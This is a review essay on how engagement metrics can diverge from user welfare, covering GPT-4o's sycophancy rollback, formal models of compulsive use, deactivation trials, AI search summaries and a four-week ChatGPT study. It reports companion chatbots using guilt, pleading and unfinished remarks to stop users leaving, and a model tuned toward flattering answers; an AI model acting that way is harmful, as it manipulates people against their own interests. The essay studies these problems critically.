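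OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to rely on such signals. A Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes a method known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff warned against overusing them. But one person who worked on the model recalls a "wow" bump in daily active users, in a passage that Low (2025) reposts.

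After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some versions first, and announce even subtle updates. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but a person can stay satisfied for years with advice that didn't help them.

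OpenAI's statements about success have since moved away from time spent. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more whether people leave having done what they came for, but also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. For business customers, OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) recommends measuring "work accomplished" rather than the number of active users. That is a better measure where someone can check the work, but it is hard to apply to personal conversations, such as one about a marriage.

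### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

Suppose that people send version A of a chatbot 20 messages a day and get 1 unit of benefit from each, while they send version B 30 messages a day and get 0.5 units from each:

version A: 20 × 1 = 20

version B: 30 × 0.5 = 15

An A/B test that counts messages would show B ahead by 50%, though its users get 25% less benefit. B would have to deliver at least 0.67 units per message to match A. If each message takes up time worth 0.4 units elsewhere, the gap widens, and A's net benefit is 12 units while B's is 3. A user of B may notice nothing wrong, since each message is still worth slightly more than the time it takes.

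The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which impulse sometimes overrides a person's reflective judgment, explains how a company could arrive at B even if it cared only about its users. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of those items has an average value of v, and the person gives up W, the value of doing something else. When that interest ends, impulse can keep the person there. Each item triggers the impulse with probability p, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items bring the reflective side nothing and still cost W each. As long as the person uses the platform at all,

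session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", the quality that makes people reach for another potato chip. The table applies their equations to a hypothetical case with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
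| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the session from 5 items to 10, but one doubles welfare while the other reduces it to zero. If p rises any further, the reflective side expects a loss from each visit and stops opening the app, so use drops from 10 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes session length leaves the user with zero welfare. The company would see steady growth until its heaviest users quit without warning.

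Return visits are a weak safeguard in this model. The person comes back as long as a visit is worth anything, so a fall in welfare from 5 to 1 would not change the return rate. Even inferring that a returning user gains something requires assuming that users correctly estimate what a visit does for them. A person who does not notice a harm can keep returning even when the visits leave them worse off.

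Moreishness is not always bad, because what appeals to impulse may also be worth more on reflection. If v in the example rose by 0.8 for each unit of p, welfare would climb from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then fall to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length would increase throughout, so a company would need other information to know when to stop raising p.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when users don't act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at a time. Users always pick whatever they value most, but the platform records only whether they pick something, not how much they value it. Nearly everyone moderately likes popular items, while niche items bore most people and delight a few. If few enough people enjoy the niche items, the platform gets the most picks by never showing them.

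Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that offers one item of each kind and drops the niche one if the user's choices suggest no interest. For a platform that gives the future great weight, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by about 53%. For one that counts only the present, engagement falls by 10.6%, so the policy would probably fail a short test. Nearly all of the 53% goes to the few niche enthusiasts, whose gains the model assumes to be enormous, so the figure is not a forecast for any real platform. But the thumbs-up button has the same defect as the recorded choice in the model, because it registers one approval whether an answer was pleasant or protected someone's savings.

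### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a point at which engagement and the user's wishes plainly conflict. They first had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics.

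In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the researchers had built, then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages after the goodbye. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people imagined using an app, saw one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to abandon the app.

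| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies increased the time users stayed and the number of messages and words they wrote. The relative increases were large, up to about sixteenfold for messages, partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. But the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half.

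Participants also rated their feelings just after the reply, and De Freitas and colleagues estimated how much of each effect each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the unfinished remark. Anger explained some of the additional messages and words under all five replies, but not the additional time, which suggests short, irritated answers. Guilt and enjoyment explained no detectable part of the effects. These estimates are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers randomized the replies, not the feelings. A follow-up with 1,160 people gives firmer support for the role of curiosity. The unfinished remark raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but did not change how enjoyable people expected further chat to be.

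The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these messages in its total.

People's intention to leave the app rose sharply after the grab, the plea and the demand. It did not rise detectably after the unfinished remark, even though people rated that remark as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. With about 190 people per reply, the study could have missed an increase smaller than about 0.3 SD, and ratings of an imaginary app poorly predict whether people delete a real one. Still, if the pattern holds, a company that watched for angry customers would remove the first three tactics and keep the unfinished remark, which delays people the most.

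### Taking the product away

Researchers can test whether a product makes people better off by surveying their well-being, asking how they would choose to use it on reflection, finding out how much money they would need to stop using it, or paying a random group to go without it. The largest trials of this kind study social media and combine several of these methods.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. Of the 61% who named less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate. This freed an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD on an index, and about 80% agreed that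 deactivating had been good for them. They also knew less about the news, by 0.19 SD, and held less polarized views. Several weeks after the trial, they were still using Facebook's mobile app 22% less than the control group.

The most recently reported of these trials is far larger. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 US presidential election. It enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone deactivated at first, both groups knew they were in a deactivation study, which should have reduced differences due to expectations alone. At the end, people reported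 how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Deactivating Facebook improved this index by 0.060 SD and deactivating Instagram by 0.041 SD. These are effects for compliers, but most people complied, so the intent-to-treat effects are only slightly smaller, at about 0.052 and 0.037 SD. The Instagram result did not pass the study's significance threshold after correction for the many outcomes examined. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD.

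The title of Marginal Revolution's blog post about the trial, *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), is a fair question. On average, the effects are equivalent to about 4% of people moving one step up the scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". They are 22% and 15% of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. These effects are small for one person but could add up across a large platform.

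Phone records from a subset of participants show that those who gave up Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but cut their total app use by only 9 minutes. People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compares using Instagram with using apps such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with spending time offline.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and both trials excluded people who would not stop using the platforms for the money offered, presumably including many who valued them most. A mood index also measures only part of welfare. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), which covers the political results of the 2020 trials, reports that people without Facebook knew less general news. Many people would count that as a loss even if they felt happier.

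Mood surveys in a randomized trial can detect effects that participants have not noticed, but the price a person puts on a product cannot reflect a harm they have not noticed.

Considered preferences are harder to observe, but people reveal something about them when they choose to limit their own future behaviour. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 adults, some of whom received a tool for setting daily limits on their own social media use. Of those who received it, 89% used it, although nobody paid them to. Their social media use fell and stayed lower, and participants were willing to pay to keep the tool. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and attributed 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to problems of self-control. The amount varied widely, with 22% of participants under 10 minutes and 32%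 over an hour.

### Whether people's choices are the better guide

An old principle in economics holds that people's choices are better evidence of their welfare than their survey answers. The deactivation trials offer it considerable support. In 2018, the median price people asked to give up Facebook for four weeks was $100 and the mean was $180, which across 172 million American users comes to $31 billion. To check whether people asked this much only because they had forgotten what life without Facebook was like, Allcott and colleagues asked them before and after the deactivation for their price to stay off another four weeks, then subtracted the change in the control group. A month without Facebook lowered the price by at most 14%. Most people said the deactivation had done them good, but they still wanted a good deal of money to continue. They may value news, invitations and contact with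 old friends for reasons that a question about happiness doesn't capture.

The same defence applies to agreeable chatbots. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users who had grown attached to it objected that the newer model did not understand them as well. Roughly 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune (2026). They had tried both models and preferred the old one, and it is not obvious why a researcher should use an index to overrule their preference.

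One reply is that people's choices conflict with one another. The same person may set a scrolling limit in the morning and scroll past midnight that night, and both acts are choices. An observer who wants to defer to that person needs some basis other than choice for deciding which one to respect. People can also keep wanting to repeat an experience after they stop enjoying it, which psychologists describe as wanting without liking. Stated prices are also less reliable than they seem. Allcott and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers easily manipulated them, and leave open whether prices or surveys should take priority.

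The more important reply is that people's choices are good evidence about things they can experience and compare, but much weaker evidence about effects they cannot see. The people who miss GPT-4o are probably the best judges of its warmth, speed or sense of humour. But while someone who goes a month without Facebook at least learns what that is like, someone whose chatbot endorsed a bad decision does not learn what a franker chatbot would have said, and so cannot take the difference into account when choosing between them.

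## What people look at when AI selects or answers first

Researchers have better records of attention than of welfare. Platforms log which items people open, how long they stay and what they ask next, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. The simplest measure is the share of a person's time or clicks that goes to each topic or source. Researchers also count follow-up questions, although people ask them both when an answer interests them and when it doesn't help them.

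### Entropy and the effective number of topics

To summarize a whole set of shares in one number, researchers often use Shannon entropy. If a person gives a share pᵢ of their attention to topic i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero when all the attention goes to one topic and highest when every topic gets an equal share. Someone who divides their listening 50%, 30% and 20% among three topics has an entropy of

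−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If the shares change to 80%, 10% and 10%, entropy falls to 0.64. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of topics, which is the number of topics with equal shares that would have the same entropy. Here it falls from about 2.8 to 1.9, although the person still follows all three topics.

Entropy does not depend on what the topics are, so a person who swaps medical research for celebrity gossip can keep the same score. It can also rise for individuals while falling for the group. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues imagine four people who each consume a different item until a recommender leads them all to the same two items. Each person's effective number of items rises from one to two, while the group's falls from four to two.

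### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

In spring 2019, Spotify tested podcast recommendations on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of recommendation and cannot show the effect of either compared with no recommendations.

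Over two weeks, personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%, entirely because more people tried a podcast. Among people who streamed at least one, the variety of their listening, measured by average entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, was 11.5% lower than in the control group. That comparison is not fully randomized, since personalization also affected who became a listener. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either kind of recommendation, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. Listeners also became less like one another. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories lay from the group's average was 6% higher with personalization.

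Some of the fall in individual diversity may come from how podcasts are labelled. A show can have several category tags, and the researchers divided each stream equally among them. A listener who streams one episode of a show with four tags therefore has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, compared with zero for a show with one tag. If the personalized picks tended to have fewer tags, measured diversity would fall even if the shows were just as varied. The researchers could not determine how much of the effect this explains.

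Personalization also increased streams from outside the home screen, such as from search and the user's own library, by 10.5%. Among people who used these other sources, the entropy of those streams was 3.3% lower. These changes suggested that the recommendations had changed what people looked for. After the experiment ended, the differences in listening and diversity quickly shrank, and some disappeared.

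The reversal is good evidence that two weeks of these recommendations did not, on average, create lasting habits. It is much weaker evidence about systems that people use for years. The shelf disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast, and Spotify did not update its picks during the test. A recommender that keeps updating can prolong an effect, as probably happened after the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform. In the following months, Spotify also varied how often its home screen showed podcasts, which complicates the later comparison.

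### Google searches with and without a summary

A recommender changes which items people see first, but an AI summary can remove the need to open any of them. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear on many of its results pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used Pew Research Center data on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

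This comparison is observational, because Google decided which searches got a summary. Summaries appeared more often for long queries and questions. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may get a summary, but may have no reason to visit a website even without one. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for query length and form and for differences between people, and the gaps remained. But they could not adjust for everything that makes a question easy to answer in a sentence. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so some pages may have changed.

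In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) solved the first problem by randomly assigning participants to groups. They recruited 1,065 American adults, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The extension recorded when Google would have shown a summary, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one.

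| Kind of search | Outcome | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced a summary | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no summary | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no summary | Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

The table excludes clicks on advertisements. When summaries appeared, they reduced the remaining clicks by 38%. When there was no summary to hide, the groups did not differ detectably, so the extension itself probably did not change people's behaviour. In a later account of the study, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. Both figures are somewhat smaller than Pew's raw gap of 47%. Part of that gap may have come from the questions people asked, but the studies also counted clicks differently and took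 place almost a year apart.

The reduction averaged about 19% across all searches, because Google produced a summary for only about 42% of them. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. When the summary appeared there, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. For summaries lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. But Google places summaries according to the query, so moving one down the page would not necessarily restore the clicks.

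*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a similar effect outside a trial. The study compared English Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in other languages, and search traffic to the English ones fell substantially after Google introduced the summaries. Figures for all Google searches are harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to the open web, but in Agarwal and Sen's trial, half of the searches without a summary also ended without a click to an outside site.

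### Satisfaction and the sources people see

Over 95% of people in both main groups of the trial either noticed no change in their search pages or were unsure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who were unsure and found that none had guessed what the extension did. Hiding the summaries raised clicks by about 60% on the affected searches, apparently without people realizing why.

Removing the summaries also did not change how people rated Google. Both groups rated their overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. That is reasonable if experience means how people feel about searching. But the survey did not test whether people found correct answers, and asking them to rate Google as a whole dilutes any effect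 confined to 42% of searches. People who did not know that the summaries were missing also had no reason to compare the two versions.

The researchers detected no difference in how often people searched, but the estimate is imprecise. The control group averaged 98 searches, and the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more when summaries were hidden. The trial also had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 that Agarwal and Sen planned to recruit in their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

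People in the AI Mode group made even fewer outside clicks, 0.36 per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google across all searches. They were also less satisfied, with ratings of about 3 out of 5. Many removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained were no longer a random group. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

When people do not open the sources, they depend more on which ones the system selected. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports an audit of links in which AI search referred to significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones than traditional search did. It also cites an experiment in which adding references made people trust AI answers more, even when the references were wrong. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) points out that different AI search systems can give substantially different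 answers to the same query, and a person using one of them does not see the others' answers.

### AI answers at The Washington Post

AI answers can also spread attention across more topics, according to a larger randomized test. In October and November 2024, The Washington Post showed some readers AI answers above the search results on its website. Other readers saw the same results without the AI answers. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's own articles. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later analysed the records of 37,561 readers.

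Readers who got AI answers searched 29% more often. They opened 18% fewer articles per search, so the number of articles per reader rose by about 6% (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06). The share of searches that led to another search, with no article in between, was 11 percentage points higher. The average reader's effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the share of the average reader's consumption that went to the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. Readers also had more in common, as the share who encountered at least one item mainly about a widely read topic rose from 37% to 55%.

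The increase in each reader's diversity depends on counting an answer as consumed whenever it appeared on screen. Lee and colleagues inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, giving each article equal weight. An answer citing five articles on different topics would add all five topics to the reader's record, even if the reader looked only at its first sentence. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant change in individual diversity, and the share of readers reached by widely read topics was slightly lower with AI answers (35% versus 37%). The experiment shows that AI answers put a wider range of news in front of people, but it does not show how much of that news they read.

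The randomization was imperfect too. The proportion of readers assigned to AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups had small but statistically significant differences before their first search. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the results, so the differences are unlikely to explain effects this large.

### A short conversation and what people weigh

Logs of clicks and searches do not show which considerations people weigh. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes which values people put first, even if the chatbot recommends nothing. The preregistered experiment had 200 American adults complete three rounds, each of which involved reading about someone's dilemma, writing at least 30 words of advice and filling in a questionnaire about their own values. In one dilemma, the person could take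 a better-paid job but would have to leave a city their partner preferred.

In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned 150 people to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about the dilemma for up to ten minutes. They instructed the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values or recommend a decision. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

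The main outcome was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social values, such as security, tradition and care for others. The questionnaire used a six-point scale. Compared with the control group, the conversations moved this balance toward personal values by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 SD). The shift came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, and people did not report caring much less about others.

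By the end of the third round, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none were significant. This was one task later, in a session that typically lasted 29 minutes. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose own scores drifted toward personal values. The shift clearly faded, though the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest lasting difference.

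The control group read a fixed AI text, so the comparison measures only the added effect of a live conversation. Because nobody went without AI in the second round, the study can't measure the total effect of consulting a chatbot. If reading the fixed text also changed people's priorities, the study doesn't capture that change. It also can't show that interaction itself caused the difference, because the conversations took about 3.7 minutes longer than reading did and could raise considerations that the fixed text left out. A group that spent the same time discussing the dilemma with another person, or thinking about it alone, would help separate these explanations.

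The conversations did affect the wording of people's advice, which shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages from another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended, so there is no evidence that the shift in values changed the advice. People's opinions of the chatbot did not significantly predict how much their priorities shifted. None of the ratings measured whether they had noticed a shift.

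### Digests and assistants that act first

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily digest that ChatGPT researched overnight using a person's past chats, feedback and connected apps. Unlike a search summary, it didn't need a question from the user. OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) that an assistant that waits for questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". A digest can overcome that limit, but it also gives the system more control over which subjects come up.

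OpenAI began retiring Pulse in June 2026, when it introduced a new page for scheduled tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026). Former users can still ask for a daily digest based on their interests and past chats, as OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* explains. Since August, free users have been able to schedule up to three tasks, each running at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. With this arrangement, the user at least decides to have a digest, though ChatGPT chooses its contents.

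Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistants, leave more of the initiative to the system. OpenAI launched them for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI, describes them as finding ways to help before the user asks, for example by noticing a higher internet bill and looking for a better deal. Suggested prompts are a milder way of raising a subject. The chatbot in the basic-income experiment used both conversation starters and a digest.

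The time people spend on a digest does not show what the digest displaces. Suppose someone spends 60 minutes a day reading about three topics, split 50%, 30% and 20%, and then gets a digest that takes 20 minutes to read and covers only their favourite topic.

| What the digest replaces | Minutes per topic | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Other reading on the favourite topic | 30, 18, 12 | 2.8 |
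| Nothing (it adds to the total) | 50, 18, 12 | 2.5 |
| Reading on the other two topics | 50, 6, 4 | 1.8 |

The company's logs would record 20 minutes in every case. Feeds of AI-generated video pose the same problem, since time spent watching them could replace other videos, sleep or time with friends. Spotify's experiment also doesn't establish whether podcasts replaced music, because its main outcomes were podcast streams and follows.

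A gradual launch does not provide the missing comparison. OpenAI's chief executive told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that starting with Pro subscribers would help the company learn how people use dots. But people who pay for the most expensive plan differ from other users in many ways. To measure displacement, a company would have to offer the assistant to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and record what both groups do elsewhere. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials used phone records to measure time spent elsewhere. For a digest, researchers would also need to record topics and sources, because people could spend the same total time reading while the range of what they read narrowed.

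## Four weeks of assigned ChatGPT use

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a few minutes with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 981 adults who used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the study to find out whether the way people talk to a chatbot, and what they talk about, affects their loneliness and social lives. The conversations contained more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

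### Nine versions of a daily conversation

Participants had to talk with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to receive a daily personal prompt, receive a daily non-personal prompt, or talk about anything. The three modes and three conversation types made nine groups of about 109 people, so a comparison between any two modes or any two types had about 327 people on each side.

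Surveys at the start and end measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and so on | 1 to 4 |
| Socializing | How many relatives and friends the person hears from, confides in or could ask for help | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | Craving the chatbot, or distress at being without it | 1 to 5 |
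| Problematic use | Compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life | 1 to 5 |

A high score is good for socializing and bad for the other three measures. All four are self-reported. The socializing score is also poorly suited to detecting change over four weeks, because it mostly counts relationships. Someone who spent fewer evenings with the same friends could get the same score at the end as at the beginning.

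*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that draws partly on this trial, reports in full who dropped out. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 39% remained in the analysis. The researchers removed 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, and 101 for using the chatbot too little. They had announced these exclusions in advance, but most depended on what people did after assignment, as in the trolley experiment, and may have made the groups less comparable. One rule, which could affect only the voice groups, removed 29 people who had been assigned a voice but typed instead. The results therefore describe people who kept to the programme.

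### Why the effects of voice disappeared

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used them more, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the conditions, so the lack of significant effects was not because the assignments changed nothing.

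Both versions use the same 981 people. The March analysis estimated the effects of voice and topic while controlling for each person's daily minutes of chatbot use, and it allowed those effects to vary with the minutes. The later abstract separates the assigned conditions from how much people chose to use the chatbot. That is a safer way to present the trial, because the assigned condition can change daily use.

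To see the problem, imagine that voice has no effect on loneliness at all. It only makes everyone talk for four minutes longer. Suppose also that lonely people talk more than others:

| | Minutes by text | Minutes by voice |
|---|---|---|
| People who are not lonely | 4 | 8 |
| Lonely people | 8 | 12 |

If an analyst compares people who talked for eight minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are. Voice then seems to protect against loneliness, although it has no effect on it. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would correctly show no effect. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for people's loneliness at the start. This would reduce this kind of error, but would remove it only if the starting survey captured everything that made lonely people talk longer.

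Another weakness is that the study made many comparisons. It compared two voices with text and two conversation types with open-ended chat on four outcomes, which makes 16 comparisons. Testing whether each difference depends on daily minutes of use adds 16 more. Even if none of these effects were real, we would expect one or two of the 32 to pass the usual 5% test.

The null result makes a large difference between voice and text unlikely in people like these over four weeks, but the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.060 SD, the size of Facebook deactivation's effect on mood. With 327 people on each side, the simple formula gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of about 0.22 SD. The trial could probably detect smaller effects on loneliness, because people's starting scores closely predicted their final scores, with a coefficient of 0.877. If the correlation was about that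 high, the smallest detectable effect was roughly 0.1 SD.

### Heavier users fared worse, but nobody assigned them to use it more

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. This became the trial's best-known result. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reported that "higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness".

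The researchers randomly assigned participants a mode and a topic and set a minimum of five minutes of use. OpenAI describes the trial as designed to identify causal insights about platform features and types of usage, and the random assignment supports such conclusions about modes and topics. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum, so the findings about amount of use are observational.

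Loneliness could instead lead people to talk to the chatbot for longer, or something else could cause both. For example, a participant who lost a job in the second week might have more time to use ChatGPT, see fewer people and feel worse. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't account for the job loss, which came later.

It doesn't even fully deal with loneliness at the start, because surveys measure loneliness with some error. Suppose that use has no effect, that each person's true loneliness stays constant, and that it has a correlation of ρ with use. Let r be the share of the variation in the starting survey that reflects real differences between people. After adjustment for the survey score, an analyst would still find an apparent effect of

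ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

in standard deviations of true loneliness per standard deviation of use. With ρ = 0.2 and r = 0.85, this comes to about 0.03. The coefficients for use in the March analysis were no larger than about 0.06 in either direction. The units may not match exactly, but a modest tendency for lonely people to talk more could account for a good part of an association that small.

The range of use was also narrow. People averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours every night.

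Following people for longer can help establish what came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. It found signs that loneliness may lead people to chatbots for company and that this use may then deepen their loneliness. This is better evidence than a single month's correlation, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

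Randomly varying the amount of use would address both reverse causation and outside causes such as a lost job. Researchers could ask one group to use ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day and another for 20. Suppose the groups actually averaged 6 and 16 minutes, and the second ended up lonelier by 0.05 SD. Dividing the difference in loneliness by the difference in minutes, as for a complier effect and under the same assumptions, gives 0.05/10 = 0.005 SD per additional daily minute, if each minute has the same effect.

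Even this design would measure the effect of assigned use, which may differ from the effect of use people choose. A person told to talk for 20 minutes may ask for recipes to fill the time, while someone who chooses to talk that long may be putting off a call to a friend. To study heavy use that people choose, researchers would have to recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and limit use for a randomly selected half, as the Facebook trials did when they paid existing users to stop.

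### What the trial cannot say without a group that had no chatbot

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks, and they socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate its effects from those of the season, answering the same survey repeatedly, or being paid to do something every day. People who join a study at a bad time also tend to feel better a month later, whatever they do.

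For the same reason, the lack of differences between the conditions does not show that ChatGPT had no effect. If all nine conditions had made people lonelier by the same amount, the comparisons between them would have come out the same. The non-personal groups help show what personal conversation adds, but they also used the chatbot.

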